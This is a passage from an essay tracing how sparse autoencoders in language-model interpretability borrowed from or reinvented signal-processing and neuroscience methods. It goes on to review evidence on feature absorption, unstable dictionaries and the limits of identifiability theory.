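In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues (2025) built the SAE's encoder from a fixed number of matching pursuit steps written out as network layers, much as Gregor and LeCun had done with ISTA. After T steps, at most T latents are active. Plain matching pursuit only guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just selected, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit guarantees this for every selected atom. In practice, Costa and colleagues found the remainder nearly perpendicular to the earlier atoms as well. Both projects name the algorithms they use and cite their origins, so these are clear cases of borrowing.

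### General and specific features

Costa and colleagues wanted pursuit because ordinary SAEs handle features badly when some are special cases of others. As a dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* describes a more troublesome fault, in which a latent that seems to represent a general feature fails to fire on some inputs that have the feature, because a latent for a more specific feature has absorbed it. The paper attributes this to the pressure for sparsity.

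In the three-atom example, suppose the first atom stands for mathematics and the second for whatever distinguishes algebra from the rest of mathematics, so that a passage about algebra gives (1, 1). Describing the passage with both atoms gives an L1 penalty of 2, while the diagonal atom, which combines them, gives 1.41 and needs only one latent. Training therefore favours a latent for "algebra, including the fact that it is mathematics", and the mathematics latent does not activate on algebra. The objective is the same as in compressed sensing, where the single atom was the right answer because it had produced the data, but here it is the wrong one.

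Signal-processing researchers had already built hierarchies into dictionaries. In 2010 Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues arranged atoms in a tree and used a penalty under which an atom could be active only if its parent was. If an algebra atom sat below a mathematics atom, for example, the mathematics atom had to be active whenever the algebra atom was. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and others introduced in 2025, address a similar problem with a different mechanism. They require a small group of latents to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then a larger group that contains the small one, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The smallest group has too little room for specialised latents, so its general latents have to fire when the input involves algebra. The name and the immediate source of the method is Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 technique for training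 nested representations in deep learning.

### Unused atoms, matching atoms and shares of a dimension

Several smaller techniques also reappeared in interpretability research. One is the resetting of dead latents, which Bricken and colleagues called resampling. Aharon and colleagues had recommended nearly the same thing in their 2006 article on K-SVD. They advised replacing an atom that few data vectors use with the data vector that the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1. Bricken and colleagues knew the classical algorithms and had tried several, but they name no source for resampling in their main text. The close likeness proves little by Skinner's test, because anyone with a spare atom would think of pointing it at the largest remaining error. Reinvention seems more likely than uncredited borrowing, though the evidence doesn't exclude either.

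The same K-SVD article contains an experiment much like the one at Conjecture. The K-SVD researchers made artificial data from 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions, learned a dictionary, and looked for the learned atom closest to each true one. They counted an atom as recovered if the cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was above 0.99, whereas Sharkey and colleagues averaged the best similarities. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Conjecture researchers described their test as a response to that paper and mentioned no earlier test. They reinvented a method that follows almost directly from the problem, because dictionary learning leaves the order and length of atoms undetermined, so any sensible score has to find the best match and disregard length.

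Fred Zhang's comment on feature dimensionality and leverage scores is worth a closer look, because it contains more than an explanation of the sum. Both quantities compare how strongly one feature, dᵢ, lies along a direction u with how strongly all the features do:

(dᵢ · u)² / Σⱼ (dⱼ · u)²

Feature dimensionality is the ratio when u is the feature's own direction, while the leverage score is the largest ratio over all choices of u. A feature's dimensionality therefore can't exceed its leverage score. Leverage scores add up to the rank of the matrix, which is at most the number of dimensions, so the dimensionalities can't add up to more than that number either. For the three atoms, the dimensionalities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, for a total of about 1.83, and the leverage scores are 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, for a total of 2.

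Zhang also noted that maximal data dimensionality, a quantity from follow-up work by Chris Olah, is the same as the leverage score. Feature dimensionality shares mathematics with the leverage score but is a different quantity. Shi and colleagues list another quantity, feature capacity, whose formula is identical to that of feature dimensionality.

### The verdicts

| Technique in interpretability | Older counterpart | Did the researchers cite it at the time? | Verdict |
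|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality (2022) | Leverage scores | No; Zhang supplied the link in a comment | Shared mathematics; reinvention in the case of maximal data dimensionality |
| Scoring by best-matching cosine similarity (2022) | K-SVD's test on artificial data | Not in their published comment | Reinvention, almost unavoidable |
| Resampling dead latents (2023) | Replacing unused atoms in K-SVD | Not for this procedure | Probably reinvention |
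| Correcting feature suppression (2024) | Refitting after the lasso | Yes, in an appendix | Probably reinvention |
| Gated SAE (2024) | K-SVD's two stages | Yes, with thanks for the inspiration | Partly borrowing |
| Top-k SAE (2024) | k-sparse autoencoder | Yes | Borrowing |
| JumpReLU SAE (2024) | Hard thresholding | Only neural-network versions | Borrowing from deep learning; shared mathematics with signal processing |
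| Inference-time optimisation and matching-pursuit SAE (2024–2025) | Gradient pursuit and matching pursuit | Yes | Borrowing |
| Matryoshka SAE (2025) | Tree-structured dictionaries | The name credits a deep-learning method | Borrowing from deep learning; a problem in common with signal processing |

Researchers tended to reinvent older solutions early on and borrow them later. Nine cases are too few to establish a trend, and the largest borrowing, the treatment of superposition as a dictionary learning problem, also came early. Still, the order makes sense, because improvised repairs can be enough to get a first SAE working, and researchers who then want a better one have a reason to consult people who have spent decades improving sparse codes.

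### The charge of renaming

In February 2023, between the Conjecture report and *Towards Monosemanticity*, Stephen Casper accused safety-minded interpretability researchers of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" existing work. *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* reports that these researchers often advised newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. Casper had also co-written a survey of interpretability in which only four of the 21 subsections on different kinds of work drew significantly on research from the safety community.

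Casper identified disentanglement as the older counterpart of superposition research. That field tries to train networks whose individual units correspond to separate factors, such as the lighting and rotation of an object. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described entangled representations in 2012, and by 2022 the literature was large enough for a survey. Casper therefore argued that much of the work on polysemantic neurons and superposition was "not very novel", and that two groups of researchers were now working on the same problems under different names. Another example of overlap with older work was Anthropic's softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete. Such competition was an old remedy for entanglement, and the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012. But Casper granted that the discussion of related work in *Toy Models of Superposition*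 was "much more thorough" than in Olah's earlier articles.

That discussion offers a kind of reply to the charge, although the paper first appeared five months earlier. According to Elhage and colleagues, disentanglement often assumes that a small number of important variables explain the data, while superposition concerns large numbers of rare features that matter only collectively. They also wrote that disentanglement researchers usually study representations with no privileged basis and try to impose one, whereas neurons already have one, so a mixed neuron is an anomaly that needs explaining. They allowed that the subjects might be connected, since superposition could be one reason disentanglement is difficult.

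The reply works for superposition but not for polysemantic neurons, though Casper's heading treats the two as one subject. When perpendicular features lie at an angle to the neuron axes, rotating the axes gives each feature its own neuron, which is what disentanglement methods aim to do. With three features in two neurons, no rotation can do this, and recovering the features requires finding a sparse solution to a system with more unknowns than equations. Bricken and colleagues likewise wrote that overcompleteness, meaning more features than neurons, separates their problem from sparse disentanglement.

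However, the defence only changes which older fields deserve credit, because overcomplete dictionaries and sparse solutions, which distinguish superposition from disentanglement, are standard topics in sparse coding and compressed sensing. Casper's charge would have been harder to answer if it had named those fields, though Elhage and colleagues had by then acknowledged both. The table supports a narrower version of the charge. Resampling, feature suppression and feature dimensionality were new names for concepts that already had names, or for closely related concepts, and new names make the older literature harder to find.

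Some readers thought the charge of reinvention was mistaken. One commenter on the post argued that reframing and reinventing have value, as Merton had argued about repeated discoveries. Another objected to Casper's example of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, saying that its resemblance to interpretability hardly amounts to reinvention.

The complaint has since appeared in *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse on the Stanford website of the linguist Christopher Potts. The verse calls SAEs "close like K-SVD" and adds that *SPINE* "set the rules way back". Potts is not neutral, since a commenter on Casper's post had listed work by Potts and others on causal abstraction among the research that the safety community was neglecting.

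### Where older answers would have helped, and where they no longer fitted

Knowing the lasso would have saved researchers the most effort. Anyone who recognised the SAE's loss as a lasso with an unknown dictionary could have predicted shrinkage, and roughly its size, before training anything. Researchers could also have used leverage scores to give a short proof of something they observed about feature dimensionality. The advice on unused atoms would have saved less effort, since Anthropic's researchers evidently found their own version without much trouble.

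K-SVD itself is hard to use at the scale of SAE training, because updating an atom requires every data vector that uses it, along with all the weights. The 8 billion activation vectors in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 512 numbers each, would fill about 16 terabytes at four bytes per number, and the algorithm would have to go through them again in every round. The statisticians' remedy for shrinkage is also hard to use at this scale, because it requires solving a new least-squares problem for every activation vector. Learning one correction per latent is less exact but adds almost no computation when running the SAE.

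Some older methods were also unsuitable for reasons besides the computation they required. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that an encoder gives an explicit formula for each latent, which helps researchers trace how one part of a network affects another through its weights. An iterative algorithm gives no such simple formula, even when its codes are better.

Replacing unused atoms carried over to large SAEs, but with problems. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few patterns that predicted which training runs would produce many dead latents, and each round of resampling disturbed the sparsity and accuracy they were trying to compare. Later SAEs mostly prevent dead latents instead of resampling them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, and almost none remained dead by the end of training.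 K-SVD similarly fits each atom to what the other atoms leave unexplained, but gradient descent does this in small steps, and the program can discard the data after each step.

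## Assumptions that came with the borrowed mathematics

Better penalties and encoders help only if a network has a definite set of features for an SAE to find. Many interpretability researchers have hoped that it does, because a complete list of features might let them check that a model will never lie, for example. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that such hopes presuppose a unique, objective way of dividing a network into features, and a method that uncovers it. The full argument that an SAE finds a network's features has five premises:

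1. Every activation vector is a sum of feature directions, x = Df.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. There is one true dictionary D.
4. The activation vectors are varied enough to determine it.
5. Training an SAE finds it.

The older fields supplied these premises along with the equation, but they also attached conditions to them.

| Premise | Where it comes from | What the older theory requires |
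|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of directions | Sparse coding assumed it of images; in compressed sensing, an engineer builds a device that adds | An exact sum, or one with little noise |
| Few features are active | All three older fields | Few active atoms compared with the number of dimensions; Olshausen and Field's penalty also treats the weights as independent of one another |
| One true dictionary | Dictionary learning | A known number of atoms, and no two sparse lists f that give the same vector |
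| The data determine it | Identifiability theorems | Enough vectors for every combination of k atoms, with weights that vary |
| Training finds it | Experiments on artificial data | No general guarantee exists; even K-SVD can stop at a wrong dictionary |

### Features that need more than one direction

Whether language models add up feature directions is an empirical question, because nobody designed them to do so. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A position on a map could be reducible, because latitude and longitude can each have a direction. The breed of a dog could also be reducible, because each breed can have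 its own direction and a dog has only one breed.

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B from one group at a time. In both models, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. When they altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the effects indicated that these models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

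An SAE can describe a circle, but nothing determines how many latents it should use. Suppose a feature can point anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Three evenly spaced atoms can reconstruct every point with nonnegative weights, but a point midway between two of them has an L1 penalty of 2. With seven atoms the highest penalty falls to about 1.11, and with 36 it falls to about 1.004. Adding more evenly spaced atoms always lowers the highest penalty slightly, and any rotation of the whole set works equally well. Two training runs could therefore divide the same circle differently, which Paulo and Belrose mention as a possible reason why SAEs learn different latents.

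Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis so that an activation vector is still a sum, but of irreducible features that may each occupy several dimensions.

The circle of weekdays may also be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The model's later layers and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that adding a time of day shifts the activation towards a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. If the weekdays are seven separate states, seven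 latents would describe them fairly well, although a list of them would not show their order.

The encoder adds the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of such a boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that no boundary separates. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues tested this in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The best latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster far from the origin, but never exceeded 0.5 for one near the origin, which no straight line separates from the others.

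Top-k SAEs had a different weakness. When five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each, a top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder that measures the distance to learned points instead of matching directions, and it handled both problems. It also had the most specific latents on activations from an image model. But distance is a natural way to identify clusters, and the experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, while superposition concerns features that occur together.

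A plain sum also can't show which properties belong to the same object. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blue triangle next to a red square. Adding the directions for blue, triangle, red and square gives the same vector as for a blue square next to a red triangle. This is Földiák's problem of ghost items in another form. A network that can tell the two scenes apart must represent something besides these four features.

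### Features that depend on one another

Features can be sparse without being independent. The word "short" begins with S, so a feature for this word never occurs without the feature for starting with S. The sparsity penalty then favours absorption, in which the latent for "short" also encodes the first letter and the general latent for starting with S stays inactive on that word.

*A is for Absorption* demonstrates this with four features that have perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, so there is no superposition. One feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. But when one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent learned the sum of both directions.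 This happened even though the data were still sparse sums of directions and the SAE still had the right number of latents.

The same thing happens in language models. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the direction for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the first latent's does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because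 it requires the general latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate.

Identifiability theorems rely on assumptions that exclude this situation. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires every combination of k atoms to occur, which is impossible if one feature never occurs without another. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a related theorem for SAEs under the weaker condition that, for each feature, there are pairs of inputs that share that feature and no other. Hierarchies violate this condition too, because any two inputs that contain "short" also share "starts with S".

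### Different dictionaries from the same data

If the data determine one dictionary and training finds it, repeating the training should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random initial weights differed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

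The SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were very clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned as its match pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

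Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between matching latents (0.46 for neurons) from two separately trained language models, which is a harder test. This sounds more encouraging, but half the latents matched less well than that, so a cut-off of 0.7 would probably accept only a little over half of them. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because correlation compares the latents' activity and cosine similarity compares their directions. However, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the two measures agree closely for latents that are fairly similar. Latents seem to be much more reproducible than neurons, but much less so than if every run found the same dictionary.

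Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change would improve). Longer training increased the overlap, so some runs may have stopped too early. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. But agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. In the toy experiment on absorption, the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, so repeated runs could agree on the wrong one.

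Even a stable dictionary would not guarantee stable interpretations. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. The restricted isometry property rules this out, but SAEs tend to violate it because ordinary latents can't be negative. Representing both a direction and its opposite therefore takes two atoms that cancel each other.

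Nelson and colleagues measured the effect by training top-k SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. The matched atoms of two SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But on a given input, only about 40% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. Allowing negative latents raised this figure to 63%.

They then added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards restricted isometry, but only for combinations of latents likely to occur in the data. The penalty made the codes from a pursuit algorithm more consistent, but those from the SAE's own encoder less so. They also replaced the encoder with a five-step one modelled on LISTA. The active latents then agreed 99.7% of the time on artificial data but only 38% of the time on Pythia, even though this SAE reconstructed Pythia's activations best. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training. Another possible cause is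 that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a few atoms from a fixed dictionary.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of atoms. An engineer compressing images can choose this number for convenience, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Bricken and colleagues had noticed feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

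Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries approach a set of canonical units, meaning ones that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. The 768-latent SAE was incomplete, because 657 of the 1,536 latents in the SAE twice its size, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in it.

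The atoms of the larger dictionaries could also be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of another SAE. It rebuilt each atom from about four of the 2,304 entries in its own dictionary. The atom for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five candidates 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and a meta-SAE is subject to the same doubts as any other SAE. Many of the parts closely resembled latents that a small SAE had learned directly from GPT-2, which strengthens the evidence.

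Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using pictures that show one of three shapes in one of three colours. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, with two active per picture. With nine latents, it can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution because only one latent is active per picture.

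The data can't rule this out if blue and square each have a fixed strength whenever they are present. Hillar and Sommer's proof requires the weights to vary, so that the vectors built from two atoms spread over a plane and identify it. Here every blue square gives the same vector, and the whole data set consists of nine points. Even a six-atom dictionary isn't unique in this case, because adding any vector v to the three colour atoms and subtracting it from the three shape atoms leaves all nine sums unchanged.

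### Trained directions and random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data to test whether training recovers a true dictionary when one exists. Each 100-entry vector was the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, which had random directions and occurred independently. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of SAE tested recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was a batch top-k SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch instead of a fixed number for each input. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its atoms.

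The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The features they recovered were almost all common ones.

This is a severe test by the standards of compressed sensing. The formula for the sharp transition, m = 2k · log(n/m), gives about 129 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, but the vectors had only 100. L1 minimisation would therefore often fail to find the right weights even with the true dictionary. However, the top-k SAE succeeded when all atoms were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. At least in that experiment, the other three SAEs failed because of how they learn.

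In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked what these scores mean by restricting what an SAE could learn. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents whose atoms had to stay close to their random starting directions. These did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random directions |
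|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a given concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A successful edit in the last test might make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French.

"Near random" needs some qualification, because the atoms could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly any feature, so an atom could learn a good deal within this limit. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the atoms completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The accuracy of detecting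 concepts barely changed, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. The descriptions are also a poor test of the atoms, because they depend on when a latent fires, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. If a new SAE clearly outperformed the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

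### The case for sparse autoencoders

Klindt and colleagues offer the most complete theoretical defence of the approach. They begin with a result from identifiability theory, which comes from another branch of machine learning. Patrik Reizinger and others proved that, under certain assumptions, a network that learns to classify its inputs perfectly will represent the underlying causes of the data up to a linear transformation. This would justify the assumption that activations are sums of directions. Klindt and colleagues then use compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover these causes if few are active at once. Nobody can compare the recovered features with the true causes, so they propose measuring how interpretable the features are, assuming that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

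Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of this defence are not yet consistent with each other. Reizinger's theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are causes, whereas superposition means that it has fewer. The theorem also concerns dense causes on a sphere, while compressed sensing needs sparse ones. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments weaken the assumption that a high interpretability score indicates the right features.

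Klindt and colleagues suggest that SAEs may disagree because their encoders are too weak. Nelson and colleagues' results support this for artificial data but not for Pythia, where a stronger encoder made the disagreement worse. Theorists have also started to prove when training finds the right features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two such results. One requires extreme sparsity and features whose directions have no positive overlap, and the other concerns an approximation to the loss that holds when the features are sparse enough.

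SAEs can be defended more modestly, without claiming that they recover a true dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For example, Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping SAE atoms, although no single atom could represent it. But a merely useful dictionary can't support a guarantee that a model will never lie, since the relevant feature might be missing or might fail to fire because another latent has absorbed it.

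SAEs have often been disappointing in practical tests. In 2025 Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported that simple classifiers detected harmful requests better when they used raw activations than when they used SAE latents, and their team lowered the priority of SAE research. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work and a study by Wu and others as evidence that SAEs underperform in applications. Making SAEs more consistent has not helped much so far. Nelson and colleagues' four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at recognising given concepts, with the ordinary top-k SAE slightly ahead. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recovered features are useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings.

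### Which failures were predictable

Anyone who had checked the conditions of the older theorems could have predicted absorption, because features that always occur together violate those conditions. They could also have predicted that codes would differ between encoders, which can happen without restricted isometry. Local minima were already a familiar problem in dictionary learning. Korznikov and colleagues write that classical theory leads one to expect good reconstruction without recovery of the right features.

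Features with several dimensions surprised SAE users more than researchers in the older fields. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers had extended compressed sensing to data on curved surfaces, but interpretability researchers started from the simpler version with fixed directions. Feature splitting is a newer problem, because it matters only if there is a correct number of features. The difficulty of testing a dictionary by describing its latents in words is also newer, because compression engineers never needed to do this. A compression engineer would count two different dictionaries as successes if they rebuilt an image equally well, but an interpretability researcher who wants to know which features a model uses can't accept both without further evidence.

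## How the researchers' training shaped the framing

A compression engineer doesn't need to care what an atom means, because the measurements are only a way to store an image. Interpretability researchers apply sparse coding in the opposite direction from most neuroscientists because they start with neurons they want to understand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually think of biological neurons as a sparse code for some input, such as an image, while interpretability researchers treat the neurons' activity as the input and look for a sparse code behind it.

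### What changes when neurons become the data

In x ≈ Df, Olshausen and Field used f for the activity of neurons, whereas interpretability researchers use x for it, and nothing in the network corresponds physically to f. The closest counterpart to f is in the larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined, which has one neuron for each feature and the kind of sparse code that neuroscientists attribute to the visual cortex.

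Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with cells that physiologists had recorded, but nobody can record from an imagined network. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real model without superposition might serve as a standard of comparison, even if it performed poorly. In other ways, interpretability researchers are much better off than physiologists. They can record every neuron's response to every input, so they don't miss the most selective neurons, as Földiák feared physiologists did. They can also change any neuron or direction and run the model again, which is how Bricken and colleagues tested their Arabic script feature.

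The argument from energy no longer applies. Nerve impulses use about 20% of the brain's energy, according to Bricken's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). Elhage and colleagues explain when such a cost would encourage each feature to have its own neuron. Suppose the brain can represent a feature with either one neuron at an activity of 5 or two neurons at 3 and 4. If the cost is proportional to activity, the single neuron costs 5 and the pair costs 7. If the cost grows more slowly, say as the square root, the single neuron's advantage is proportionally larger, at 2.2 against 3.7. But if the cost grows as the square of activity, both options cost 25, so neither has an advantage.

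In most artificial networks, a silent neuron takes as much computation as an active one, and the network can gain a lot by using each neuron for several features. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activity can stand in for the energy that a biological neuron uses to fire. When Elhage and colleagues added this penalty to their toy models, it removed superposition but increased the loss.

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to using energy only for the neurons they need. They divide their neurons into groups and run only a few groups on each input, so neurons that deal with German need not run on French text. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such models to have less superposition. They also considered an extreme case in which a model uses computation only for active neurons. Their preliminary calculations suggested that superposition would then be somewhat worse than giving each feature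 its own neuron, with the gap closing only in the limit.

The sparsity penalty in an SAE has the same form as Olshausen and Field's, but it represents only an assumption about features. In neuroscience, the penalty can represent both an assumption about images and the energy an animal uses when its neurons fire.

The reversal also made it harder to translate terms between the two fields. For example, neuroscientists call a code "distributed" in at least two senses, which Elhage and colleagues illustrate with sixteen pictures showing four shapes in four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per picture. A distributed code can use four neurons for shape and four for colour, or only four neurons in total, with a different on-off pattern for each picture. The eight-neuron code separates independent features, while the four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons, and only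 the four-neuron code resembles superposition. Elhage and colleagues knew of no term in the neuroscience literature for the hypothesis that features are directions, and said this might reflect their own ignorance, so they seem to have approached the field as outsiders.

Some neuroscientists had already made the same reversal, including Hillar and Sommer in their work on compressed signals between brain areas, and Agarwal and colleagues in their analysis of recordings from rats. A researcher with a background in neuroscience could have come across either use of the equation.

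### How compressed sensing entered the toy models

According to the contribution statement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Chris Olah suggested the toy model and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain "clarified our understanding of the connection to compressed sensing". The word "clarified" suggests the group had already noticed the connection.

Schiefer had relevant experience. A Nicholas Schiefer at MIT, presumably the same person, coauthored an algorithms paper in November 2022, *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It is about neural networks that process graphs, in which nodes repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours. Each node has a label, which can be written as a list of F numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network has to tell whether two nodes'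 neighbourhoods contain the same labels, which it can do by adding up the lists in each neighbourhood and comparing the totals.

Sending whole lists would be wasteful, so each node sends only the dot products of its list with a few random lists of zeros and ones. For each random list, the nodes' dot products add up to the dot product of that list with the total, so no node needs the total. If two totals differ, their dot products with a random list also differ with a probability of at least one half. With log₂ F random lists, the chance of missing the difference is at most 1/F. For F = 1,024, each node sends ten numbers instead of 1,024, with a chance of error of about 0.1%.

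Like compressed sensing, this method relies on the fact that a few random sums can preserve what matters about a long list of mostly zeros. It is not compressed sensing, because the network only has to tell the totals apart and never reconstructs them. The paper has eight authors and no record of who had which idea, so it shows only that Schiefer worked with people who used such methods.

Elhage and colleagues thank Piotr Indyk for advice. His MIT web page lists courses on signal processing, embeddings and "sketching", the summarising of large data sets in a small amount of memory. Indyk also coauthored the 2010 lower bound in the appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is unclear whether Schiefer already knew the bound or Indyk suggested it, but in either case the connection with Indyk probably influenced the appendix a good deal.

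In the appendix, Elhage and colleagues also ask how few measurements any method could work with, which is the kind of question theorists of algorithms ask. They did not expect the toy network to be useful for recovering sparse vectors. A signal-processing engineer might have tried to improve the decoder instead.

Compressed sensing was one of several influences on "Toy Models of Superposition". Elhage and colleagues name Arora and colleagues' work on word senses as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and credit Gabriel Goh with extending it to other vectors. Goh, who had used dictionary learning on a network's activations, also gave them detailed feedback on the paper.

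Much of the language in *Toy Models of Superposition* comes from physics. Elhage and colleagues describe "energy level" jumps during training and compare one of their results to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a plane behave as if they carried a fraction of their usual charge. They credit the term "virtual neurons" to Adam Jermyn, a former research fellow in computational astrophysics who later scored the latents for *Towards Monosemanticity*.

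### Trenton Bricken's route from memory to sparse autoencoders

Trenton Bricken's career is the best-documented link between neuroscience and SAEs. Bricken writes on his personal web page that he designed his own undergraduate major at Duke University, in biological and artificial intelligence, and then did doctoral research at Harvard on how far machine learning and neuroscience converge. He gave a talk at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in May 2022, four months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. He also spent time there as a visiting researcher, and in his thesis he thanks Bruno Olshausen and Pentti Kanerva for making the visit possible.

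The thesis begins with Kanerva's 1988 model, sparse distributed memory. Each neuron in the model has an address, a long list of zeros and ones. To store a pattern, the model writes it into every neuron whose address is close enough to the pattern's address. A neuron close to several patterns stores them on top of one another, which Bricken calls a superposition. To retrieve a pattern from a noisy version of it, the model reads every neuron near the noisy version and takes the pattern that appears most often.

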